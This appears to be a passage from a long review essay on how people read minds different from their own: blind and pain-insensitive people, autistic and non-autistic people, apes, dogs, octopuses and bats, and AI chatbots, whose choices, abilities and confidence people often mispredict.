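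A more demanding task is to judge whether a hand pictured at an odd angle is a left or a right hand. As *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains, people take longer when it would be awkward to put their own hand in the position shown, which suggests that they imagine the movement to solve the task. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors on this task than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later. So vision is enough to recognise most hand actions, but experience of having the hand helps people judge exactly how it is turned.

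The paper on facial expressions similarly reports that some people paralysed in the face from birth can recognise expressions efficiently, although they have never made them. The paper calls this an existence proof, meaning it shows that people can recognise expressions without motor simulation, but not that most people do. It also notes that the two participants it singles out may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate for their paralysis.

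An observer can also recognise that somebody is hammering without knowing why. These experiments show that people can identify an action without having the kind of body that performs it, but identifying an action is only the first step in attributing a mental state.

### The double empathy problem

Autism is a harder case because it involves more than a single missing sense or limb. For decades, psychologists attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in autistic people. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* quotes publications that call mindreading difficulties "universal" in autism. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, which he called the double empathy problem. In his account, two people who experience the world and express themselves differently will each find the other hard to read, and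 observers from the majority will tend to blame the minority. If he is right, non-autistic people should misread autistic people, and autistic people should understand one another better.

Edey and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2016 with a task in which participants say what moving triangles are thinking or feeling. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* explains that non-autistic experimenters had made all the animations in earlier studies. Edey and colleagues instead had autistic and non-autistic adults make their own, for example by moving one triangle so that it "surprised" the other, and then interpret animations from both groups. The autistic participants struggled with the non-autistic animations, as in earlier research, but the non-autistic participants had similar trouble with the autistic ones. *Empathy and Interest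 Towards an Autistic Person* quotes Edey and colleagues as writing that "typical adults exhibit mind-blindness towards those with autism."

The difficulty may come from differences in how people move. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* reports that how closely an observer's own movements resemble the animator's helps predict how well the observer interprets the triangles. This similarity is more specific than both people being autistic or both being non-autistic, so two non-autistic people could misread each other if one moved the triangles slowly and smoothly and the other in quick jerks.

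Another 2016 study, by Sheppard and colleagues, used real people's reactions instead of triangles. Non-autistic observers watched videos of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to something an experimenter had just done, and found the autistic people harder to read. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) showed videos from this research to new groups of non-autistic adults, who rated the autistic people less favourably. People who were easier to read got better ratings (*r* = 0.58 in one study and 0.63 in the other), whether or not they were autistic. Observers may dislike people they can't read, or something else, such as an open, friendly manner, could make someone both easier to read and easier to like.

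There is less evidence here for the second prediction. In Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson's *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (2023), autistic and non-autistic people both said they were better at reading members of their own group. Autistic respondents rated their ability to read other autistic people at least as highly as non-autistic respondents rated theirs. But people can be wrong about how well they understand someone, so these ratings are evidence of confidence more than accuracy.

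### Passing a story along a chain

The best-known experiment on double empathy, which Crompton and colleagues published in 2020, used a version of the game Telephone. The first person in a chain heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost them faster. Participants also felt more rapport with people from their own group.

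*Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* makes clear that the study's 72 participants formed only nine chains, three per condition. People in the same chain are not independent. If the second person leaves out a detail, the next six never hear it, so one forgetful participant can lower most of the chain's scores. The original regression treated the 72 people as independent observations, which made the result look more certain than it was.

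Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They preregistered their predictions, planned 54 chains of six people, and used an analysis that accounts for the links within a chain. The people in each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage.

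| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 311 |
| Autistic and non-autistic chains | No significant difference | No significant overall difference, but autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster (*p* = 0.042) |
| Mixed chains | Lost information faster than the others | No significant difference from the others |
| Rapport | Higher within each group than between groups | Highest in non-autistic chains, with autistic and mixed chains about equal |

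The first study's main evidence for double empathy was that mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic people passed on information less well than chains of only one group. The larger study did not replicate this disadvantage, and its data give some support for there being none. They favoured a model that ignored the type of chain over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. The larger study mostly replicated the other result, that autistic people pass information to one another about as well as non-autistic people do.

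Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden an effect, since people also differ in age, gender and ethnicity. They add that younger autistic people may work harder to hide their autism, which could make mixed conversations go more smoothly. Both explanations for the missing effect are possible, but the first study had too few chains for us to safely assume that the effect exists.

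Retelling a story is also a poor test of mindreading, because a participant can repeat what she heard without any idea of what her listener is thinking. The failed replication therefore removes one argument for double empathy but doesn't affect the evidence from the animations and the videos. Non-autistic people seem to misread autistic people in some tasks, but studies haven't shown that this makes them worse at exchanging information.

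### Placing a mind among the minds one has met

Conway and colleagues use their Mind-space account to suggest why understanding might fail in both directions. They model it on research about faces. Psychologists often treat a face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary, such as the distance between the eyes. People learn these dimensions from the faces around them, and tend to be worse at telling apart kinds of faces they have seldom seen. Conway and colleagues propose that people learn the dimensions of minds in the same way.

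Suppose Priya's manager sends her only the message "Can we talk at four?", and a colleague wonders whether Priya thinks she is in trouble. The colleague has learned from other people that someone very anxious would think so 70% of the time and someone of ordinary temperament 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The colleague is 60% sure that Priya is very anxious, so her estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Then she hears that Priya always gets to the station two hours early, which she considers three times as likely for someone very anxious as for someone of ordinary temperament. This raises her confidence that Priya is very anxious to 82%, and her estimate that Priya thinks she is in trouble to 61%.

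The colleague relies on knowing how habits go with temperament, and how temperament goes with beliefs in this kind of situation, rather than on imagining what she would think if she got the message herself. Both patterns may be wrong for someone outside the population she learned them from. Crompton and colleagues note that autistic people often speak more directly, and that non-autistic people sometimes take this as rudeness. In Mind-space terms, a non-autistic listener may have learned that blunt people tend to be hostile. She may then place a blunt autistic colleague near the hostile end and expect him to resent her, and each step would be reasonable for most of the people she has met.

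The account predicts that an observer will make more mistakes about a mind outside the range she has met, both in placing it in the space of minds and in inferring its states from that position. If the mind is only further along a familiar dimension, she can extrapolate. Someone who has known forgetful people can expect a man with severe amnesia to repeat a question, though she may not foresee that he will greet her as a stranger. If the mind varies in a way she has never had to represent, she has no dimension on which to place it and will probably treat it as a familiar mind with some odd habits. Contact with such minds should help in both cases by extending the space.

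The account doesn't easily explain one autism finding. Most autistic people spend their lives among non-autistic people, so they should have learned the majority's dimensions well. If exposure were all that mattered, they should read non-autistic people better than non-autistic people read them. Yet the autistic participants in Edey's experiment struggled with the non-autistic animations. Exposure may help only with accurate feedback about what others were thinking, or similarity of movement may matter in its own right.

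Direct support for the account is still limited. In Long and colleagues' study, participants who judged the interviewees' traits more accurately also judged their thoughts more accurately, but someone who paid closer attention to the recordings would do well at both. A stronger test would be to give observers false information about a person's temperament and check whether their estimates of that person's thoughts changed to match.

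### What the people in these experiments had in common

Learned knowledge can replace missing experience for some judgements. Blind adults can work out how someone will feel about what she has seen, and people who have never felt pain can say which familiar situations are painful and can recognise pain in a face. These abilities are hard to reconcile with any theory that requires an observer to have had the same experience as the person she is trying to understand.

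However, the blind listeners could draw on much else. A blind listener has never seen a love letter, but she knows what it is to be loved, and she knows from hearing that people can learn about things they aren't touching. Her memory, drives and ways of reaching a decision are like a sighted person's, and these make up most of a human architecture. In the terms used for Sally and the dog, she lacks one sense that sighted people have, and the stories left the rest of the mind unchanged.

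For years, sighted people also told her about seeing, in a language she shared with them, and corrected her mistakes. The patients did worst with the silent clips, where they had neither an expression to read nor a description from someone who knew how much it hurt. The experiments did not test whether any of these participants know what seeing or pain is like.

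## How well do people read animals?

Animals are a good test of whether mindreading works on minds that aren't human. They differ from us in more than a single sense or limb. The ancestors of chimpanzees separated from ours six or seven million years ago, and those of octopuses more than 500 million years ago. Animals also can't explain how we have misread them, as a sighted person can when a blind friend has the wrong idea about seeing. A dog can't tell its owner, for example, that it was frightened rather than ashamed.

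People readily try to read minds, even in simple shapes. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* reports that viewers attributed intentional actions, character traits and even mental states to the shapes. Of the 34 viewers who were simply asked to write down what happened, only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The triangle animations in Edey's experiment on autism follow the same tradition.

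Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental characteristics to nonhuman things. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes. People know far more about humans than about anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first, and they correct it only if they know something better. They also want to explain and predict what is around them, especially when it behaves erratically. Finally, they want company, so lonely people should anthropomorphise more. The theory covers pets, gadgets and gods, and it could help explain why some people think chatbots are conscious.

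Loneliness can strengthen someone's impression that an animal has a certain feeling, but it has no bearing on what the animal feels, so the strength of the impression is poor evidence that it is correct. Perceived similarity to humans also has a strong influence on these impressions. *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998) reports close correlations between how similar to humans people consider something and how much intelligence and human-like experience they attribute to it.

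Spunt, Ellsworth and Adolphs (2017), in *The Neural Basis of Understanding the Expression of the Emotions*, scanned people's brains while they looked at the faces of humans, other primates and dogs. Participants then judged whether an emotional description such as "annoyed" or a physical one such as "baring teeth" suited each picture. For all three groups of faces, judging emotions selectively activated prefrontal and anterior temporal regions that earlier studies had linked to explaining causes. Human and animal faces activated these regions similarly even when participants were only looking, and the degree of similarity varied with how much mental capacity participants believed animals have.

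The researchers conclude that attributing emotions to animals is no less justified than attributing them to other people. The scans support a narrower claim, that people use much the same process to read emotions in both. People could still misread animals, just as a Spanish speaker who uses her Spanish to read Portuguese will sometimes get a word badly wrong.

### Ape gestures and ape faces

To measure accuracy, researchers need a right answer that doesn't come from the people they are testing. In *Towards a great ape dictionary*, Graham and Hobaiter (2023) inferred a gesture's meaning from how other apes respond to it. If a chimpanzee scratches itself loudly and stops once another begins to groom it, the gesture presumably meant "groom me".

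In one study, people watched 20 clips of chimpanzees and bonobos making ten common gestures. Each clip showed only the gesture, and participants chose its meaning from four options. The analysis covered 5,656 people who had never worked with primates. They were right 52.1% of the time, or 57.3% if they also read a line about what the apes were doing, compared with 25% by guessing. They beat chance on nine of the ten gestures. The exception was shaking an object, which apes use to invite sex, to ask for grooming or to make another ape move away.

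The 25% figure assumes that the wrong options were as tempting as the right one, and in some clips an ape that wanted food was next to the food. Even so, people who had never studied apes did well. Graham and Hobaiter leave open whether humans have inherited an understanding of these gestures or work them out because apes have similar bodies and social goals. Some gestures also resemble the action they request, so it isn't hard to guess what an ape wants when it pushes another one. The experiment tested whether people knew what one ape wanted another to do, which they could get right without knowing how the first ape felt.

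*Comparing emotion inferences from dogs* (Sullivan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an animal's resemblance to us or our experience with it matters more for reading emotions in its face. Chimpanzees and bonobos have faces more like ours, but most people know dogs much better. Participants saw photographs cropped to the face and chose from four emotional states in the first study and three in the second, with "neutral" among the options.

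| What participants judged | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ape gestures, clip only | 52.1% | 25% |
| Ape gestures, with a line of context | 57.3% | 25% |
| Human faces, first study | 95% | 25% |
| Dog faces, first study | 60% | 25% |
| Chimpanzee and bonobo faces, first study | 46% | 25% |
| Human faces, second study | 79% | 33% |
| Dog faces, second study | 61% | 33% |
| Chimpanzee and bonobo faces, second study | 48% | 33% |

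Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experience with a species matters more for reading it than its resemblance to humans. In the first study, people with more experience of a species were slightly more accurate about it (*r* = 0.19 for dogs and 0.27 for apes), but the second study's results don't show this. Dogs may also be easier to read because domestication has changed their facial muscles in ways that help them communicate with people.

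Resemblance can mislead. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth may be signalling that it is no threat, but a human is likely to see a smile. We calculate from the differences reported in the first study that participants recognised about 68% of the neutral ape faces but only 28% of the sad ones, barely better than guessing. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people may simulate an ape's expression as if it were human, and go wrong because apes use different muscles to express the same emotion. They did not test this, but we would expect this kind of mistake from someone simulating a mind in a body that only looks like their own.

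### Reading dogs

The right answers in this experiment are less certain than those for gestures. The researchers counted a dog as happy if it was playing, sad if someone had left it tied up alone, and scared if a vet was handling it. These assumptions are sensible, but an ordinary dog owner would make them too.

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne tested how much people depend on such assumptions. They filmed a dog in pleasant situations, such as being offered a treat, and unpleasant ones, such as being told off. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, students could tell the two kinds apart when they saw the whole scene. When the researchers removed everything but the dog, the students' average ratings no longer differed between the two.

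In a second experiment, the researchers edited the videos so that the dog seemed to be reacting to something else. In one example from ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025), viewers thought a dog was agitated when it seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to its leash. Most participants still said they had judged by the dog's behaviour.

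The experiments did not establish what the dog felt. It may have behaved much the same in both kinds of situation, in which case nobody could have told them apart without the background. Using the situation as evidence is also reasonable, since most dogs like walks. The second experiment is more worrying because it suggests people hold on to their assumption even when the dog's behaviour contradicts it. An owner who does this could miss that a dog is in pain if nothing around it looks painful.

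People also make more specific mistakes. Tina Bloom and Harris Friedman photographed a police dog while its handler tried to make it happy, sad, surprised, disgusted, angry or afraid. According to *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways*, participants recognised the happy photographs but rated the neutral ones just as happy, and they confused several of the negative emotions. Anger seems easier to recognise. In the second study by Sullivan and colleagues, people recognised about 74% of angry dog faces but 52% of happy ones.

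Practice doesn't reliably correct these mistakes, and someone can spend years with dogs without finding out when she has misread one. *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu* reports that people recognise anger and happiness in dogs from an early age but learn to recognise dogs' emotions mainly through experience, and that adults do better if they grew up in a culture that values dogs. But in Molinaro and Wynne's first experiment, people with more experience of dogs were less likely to identify negative states.

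The best-known example is the "guilty look". Owners who think a dog feels guilty usually point to its lowered head, hunched body and averted eyes, but *Owners’ Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats* notes that these are typical of a fearful or submissive dog. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced*, found that neither the dog's behaviour nor evidence of a misdeed affected whether owners reported the look. They suggest that dogs might show it only when their owner is scolding them.

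*Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations* reports that owners in an experiment by Hecht and colleagues could tell whether their dog had done something forbidden while they were out, helped by changes in how it greeted them. But a dog that expects a scolding may greet its owner differently without feeling any guilt. An owner could therefore correctly predict that the bin has been knocked over and still be wrong about what the dog feels.

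If people judge dogs by consulting their own feelings, cheerful people should think dogs look happier. In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) tested this by showing students photographs that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood. The students then rated videos of three dogs against a black background. Photographs of people, objects and landscapes changed the students' moods considerably but had no detectable effect on how they rated the dogs.

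A second experiment used photographs of dogs, and the effect was the opposite of what was expected. Students who had seen cheerful photographs rated the dogs in the videos as less happy than students who had seen sad ones. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Perhaps an ordinary dog looks glum after several happy ones, but Molinaro and Wynne doubt that existing accounts of contrast effects fully explain the result. In their earlier study, people in a better mood rated the dog more positively, but the researchers had not manipulated mood, so something else may have influenced both mood and ratings.

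These results count against the idea that people just read their current mood into a dog. They don't rule out a more careful simulation, in which an owner imagines being offered a walk and attributes the resulting pleasure to the dog. Such a simulation would explain why people pay so much attention to the situation, but so would relying on a rule such as "dogs like walks".

### From mammals to octopuses

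Some biological evidence supports attributing basic emotions to other mammals. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences* reviews experiments in which electrically stimulating corresponding regions deep in the brain produced similar emotional behaviour, including fear, rage and play, in every mammal tested. Animals also tended to seek some kinds of stimulation and avoid others, which suggests that the stimulation did more than move their muscles. Someone who attributes fear to a dog is therefore relying on brain systems that dogs and humans probably share. Guilt is a riskier guess, because it seems to require some idea of having done wrong.

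Being closely related to us does not by itself make an animal easy to read. Molinaro and Wynne cite a finding that people recognise emotions better in dogs than in tree shrews, which are more closely related to us but unfamiliar to most people.

Octopuses lack mammalian emotional circuits, but some of their behaviour still makes sense to us. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, compares an octopus that inflates itself when threatened to a mammal whose fur stands on end. If the danger is severe and close, the octopus shoots away and releases ink, as a mouse would dart into its burrow. If it only anticipates danger, it may camouflage itself, as a mouse may freeze. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance and asks what an animal should do to avoid being eaten could predict much of this without knowing how an octopus's brain works.

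It is hard to say how accurately people read octopuses, because there are no well-known experiments like those on apes and dogs. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so it is hard to tell what a signal means from how another octopus responds. Researchers could show people a clip of a predator approaching an octopus and ask whether the octopus will hide or flee, but this would test only whether people can predict its behaviour. To test whether people recognise an octopus's emotions, researchers would first have to know which emotions it has, if any, and they couldn't simply reuse the labels they apply to dogs.

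### Two opposite mistakes

Scientists have long warned against anthropomorphism. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Caution also has practical value, because an owner who mistakes a dog's fear for guilt may scold the dog and frighten it more.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss replied in 2014 that people can also make the opposite mistake of denying an animal a human-like trait that it has, which they call anthropectomy. They think researchers often assume by default that an animal lacks such a trait, and demand evidence only from those who claim that it has one. This makes anthropomorphism less likely but anthropectomy more likely, and Andrews and Huss see no good general reason to prefer one error to the other.

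I think they are right that neither answer should be the default. A vet who wrongly decides that a dog is in pain may give it an unnecessary drug, and one who misses real pain may leave it to suffer. But their argument doesn't make any particular attribution more likely to be true. The guilty look also shows that the choice is rarely between a human-like explanation and a purely mechanical one. The main alternative to guilt is fear, which humans feel too, and researchers prefer it because it fits the circumstances in which the look appears.

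### What is it like to be a bat?

Someone who correctly recognizes that an animal is afraid may still miss much of what it is experiencing. In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. He chose bats because most people accept that they have experiences, as mammals, but many bats navigate by echolocation, which is unlike any sense most of us have. They perceive the size, distance and movement of objects from the echoes of their calls.

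Nagel pointed out that he could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But this would only tell him what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He had only his own experience to draw on, and adding to it or subtracting from it would not give him the bat's.

Nagel's argument is compatible with knowing a lot about bats. A biologist can predict that a hunting bat will call faster as it closes in on a moth, and can find out the smallest object the bat can detect. Nagel thought we could reasonably believe that bats feel pain, fear and hunger, and could describe their sonar as a kind of three-dimensional perception. But he denied that we can form an adequate idea of what these experiences are like for the bat. He thought the same problem arises between people, for example when he tried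 to conceive of the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

Alonso (2019), in *Understanding Other Conscious Minds*, helps explain why learning more facts doesn't seem to close this gap. He argues that people can attribute experiences to others by theory or by simulation, but that simulation represents the experiences better. If you are looking at the *Mona Lisa*, I can describe what you see as a woman with a faint smile, or I can imagine seeing the painting from where you are standing. What I imagine can capture your viewpoint, the exact shape of the face, many details at once and something of how the experience feels. Alonso thinks people can't put all this into a theory, because a theory has to describe an experience while a simulation reproduces it. He allows that a being with a far better theory might be able to.

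Alonso cites an experiment by Bio, Webb and Graziano as evidence that people do simulate what others see. Participants looked down on a drawn figure and judged whether it could see an object. Their response times depended on whether the object was to the figure's left or right. People process information from one side of their own visual field better than from the other, and Alonso argues that this bias could affect the task only if participants imagined the figure's view. His claim that this is the only possible explanation is too strong, because moving the object from the figure's left to its right also moved it on the screen.

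If simulation represents an experience by reproducing it, people can simulate only experiences that their own minds can produce at least roughly. Most of us can do this for another person looking at a painting, and perhaps partly for a dog that is afraid. When we try to simulate a bat's sonar, we can picture a dark cave or imagine hearing echoes, but these are human sights and sounds. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so they may get closer, though they still hear with human ears and brains.

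A simulation can also be vivid and wrong. Alonso uses "understanding" an experience to mean being able to represent it, not knowing that the representation is correct. An owner who remembers being caught doing something shameful can form a detailed idea of guilt and attribute it to a dog that is only afraid of her.

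## How well do people predict AI systems?

A chatbot shares no ancestors with us and has no body, but unlike a dog or an octopus it answers questions in fluent English. Predictions about it are also easier to check, because researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times and compare its answers with what people expected. This shows only what the chatbot does, and it is as hard to establish whether a chatbot has any experience as whether a bat does.

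### Treating a machine as a mind

Psychologists have used simple games to test whether people mentalise about machines. In 2002, Helen Gallagher and colleagues scanned participants' brains during games of rock, paper, scissors. Participants believed they were playing a person in some rounds and a computer in others. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) was more active when they thought the opponent was human.

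In a 2008 study by Sören Krach and colleagues, participants played a game of cooperation and betrayal against a laptop, a plain robot that could press buttons, a robot built to look human, and a person. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) and the right temporoparietal junction rose as the opponent became more human-like. But participants also enjoyed the game more with more human-like opponents, so some of the mPFC activity may reflect how much they cared about the opponent.

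In both experiments the opponents' moves were random, so mentalising could not have helped anyone predict them. The scans show that a human appearance, or just the belief that an opponent is human, makes people respond more as they do to a mind, but the scans don't measure how accurately people predict an opponent's moves.

People attribute experience to chatbots too. In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of 300 American adults saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. That group would include someone who thought the chance was only 2%. People who used ChatGPT more often also attributed more experience to it, but this doesn't show that using it changed their views, because people who already find it lifelike may choose to use it more.

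According to *Position* (2024), AI experts also feel drawn to interpret an opaque technology through their own human experience, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against doing so. Yin and colleagues hold that people who apply theory of mind to AI systems attribute mental states the systems don't have. Even if that is right, the attributions might still yield good predictions, just as thinking that a chess program "wants" her queen helps a player predict its moves.

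### Predicting what an assistant will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested such predictions. In the study, 300 people in the United States made nine choices about gambling, waiting, sharing and strategy. They then predicted how an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose, on average, on behalf of a busy human user. They read the exact instructions the chatbot had received, and earned a bonus whenever their prediction was within 10% of the right answer.

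| Decision | Participants' own average | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives two tokens for each one given | 29 | 33 | 64 |
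| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess in a game won by whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8 to 20% of the way from the average human choice to GPT-4o's. In the other, the first gamble in the table, the average prediction was further from GPT-4o's choice than the average human choice was.

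GPT-4o's choices don't fit an obvious human character. It gave strangers about half of its user's tokens, which looks generous, yet it usually refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Taking the intentional stance doesn't predict both choices either. An observer who expected GPT-4o to maximise its user's earnings would have been right about the dilemma, because in this version refusing to cooperate earns a player 10 tokens more whatever the other player does. But she would have wrongly expected it to give strangers nothing.

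The figure for the dilemma may be unreliable. He and colleagues labelled cooperation "A" and the alternative "B", and measured how likely GPT-4o was to answer "A", so a preference for one letter over the other could have affected the result. They also made GPT-4o answer without writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted the average choices of other participants instead. Their average predictions were much closer to the truth. They expected 56% cooperation when the actual rate was 55%, and 24 tokens given away when the actual average was 20.

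These average predictions are only weak evidence that people understand other people better than they understand GPT-4o. If every participant had predicted her own choice, the average prediction would have matched the average human choice exactly, but the same method would have failed for GPT-4o. Participants could therefore have produced these results by treating people and GPT-4o alike, without knowing anything in particular about either.

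Individual predictions suggest that participants treated GPT-4o and other people similarly. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected the chatbot to give away about 3.5 more. He and colleagues found a link between people's own choices and their predictions in every problem, and on average it was 87% as strong for predictions about GPT-4o as for predictions about other people.

One sharing problem, with 200 tokens, appeared only in the prediction stage, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. How generous they had been in the other sharing problems explained 10 to 18% of the variation in their predictions for this one, while their willingness to gamble explained at most 4%. They seem to have attributed their own generosity to the chatbot, not just their specific earlier answers.

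The instructions contained no information about the user's tastes, so GPT-4o could not fit its choices to a participant's tastes, though she might reasonably expect a good assistant to do what she would want. People with more experience of AI systems projected about as much as others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

#### When projection leads people to delegate

He and colleagues also work out how much projection could harm someone who lets an AI system decide for her. Suppose the system always chooses what suits the average user, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between that choice and the one she prefers. A user whose taste is 1.6 units from the average loses 2.56 by delegating. If she projects 40% of her difference onto the system, she expects its choice to be only 0.96 units from her preference, for a loss of 0.92.

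Suppose she could also follow her own taste without studying the details of the decision, and lose 1 on average. If studying them is too much trouble, she will delegate and lose 2.56 instead. Someone whose taste is 1.7 units from the average expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses only 1. The person with the more unusual taste does better because her mistake is too small to change her decision.

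The numbers here are illustrative, though a projection of 40% is within the range the experiment found. Newer models may behave more as people expect, which would shrink the errors in the table. Projection would be harder to remove this way, because if users with different tastes each expect the same model to share theirs, most of them must be wrong whatever it does.

### Predicting what a model can do

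Users also have to guess which tasks a system can handle. With people, success at one task helps predict success at others. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly add fractions, because she had to learn fractions first.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For each judgement, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

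For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other. They saw no connection between a question about a sitcom and one about arithmetic, for instance. When they did see a connection, it usually made sense by human standards. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered their expectations for a hard one, while a right answer to the easy question barely raised them.

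Some of these sensible inferences failed for Llama 2, a model from Meta. Participants who saw a correct answer to the first question in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second right, but it got the second wrong.

| Llama 2 answered correctly | Llama 2 answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An economics question that required calculating how much people spend out of extra income | A sum with several small positive and negative numbers |
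| Which position Claire ends up playing after a series of swaps in a football team | Which position Alice ends up playing in a nearly identical puzzle |
| What morality is based on, according to Hume | Whether it is clearly wrong to stab someone or to take away a child's games for skipping school |

A person who had read Hume but couldn't answer the last question would be alarming. For an LLM, reproducing a fact about a philosopher may have little to do with applying a moral judgement in a set format.

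A more capable model can be less useful to someone who misjudges it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly restrict the first model to arithmetic and get every answer right. If she sees the second solve a multivariable problem, she will probably trust it with all three subjects. If she then asks it equal numbers of questions in each, a third of the answers she gets will be wrong.

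To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate participants' judgements and compared its predictions with the performance of eight LLMs. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched the predictions best when mistakes mattered little, and worst when a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. The second result is fragile, because the scores in that condition ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 and depend on how well the small model captured what people believe.

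The failures may also be out of date, because current models are far better at arithmetic and puzzles than Llama 2 was. The underlying mistake is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for the model. He and colleagues cite experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people made this assumption about LLMs, and a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants did worse with GPT-4's help on a task just beyond its abilities. Even as models improve, users still have to find out which tasks they can do.

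### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A user who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge how sure the speaker is. Colleagues tend to answer quickly and in detail when they know the answer, and to hesitate when they are guessing.

An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is something like a degree of confidence, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this confidence the text conveys to readers. Across the experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

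The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about their likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

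On the multiple-choice questions, participants were also too confident in the models' answers overall. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so participants who were used to more reliable answers would have expected too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

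In a second experiment, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", as they would if a person had said it. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

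When a person gives a long answer, its length is a fair clue that they know the topic, since it takes some knowledge to say a lot about it. Users applied the same clue to an LLM, which can write a hundred fluent words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

This problem seems easier to fix than the others. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. In those cases, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. The words meant roughly what they would mean from a person, so participants didn't need a new theory of machine minds to interpret them.

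### When a model explains itself

If an LLM could describe how it reaches its answers, it might help people learn to predict it, just as a sighted friend can correct a blind person's ideas about seeing.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers. Each trial showed a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a related follow-up question. Participants were told to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up rather than give their own. They did this first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

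Explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the evidence is stronger that explanations make people more confident that they can.

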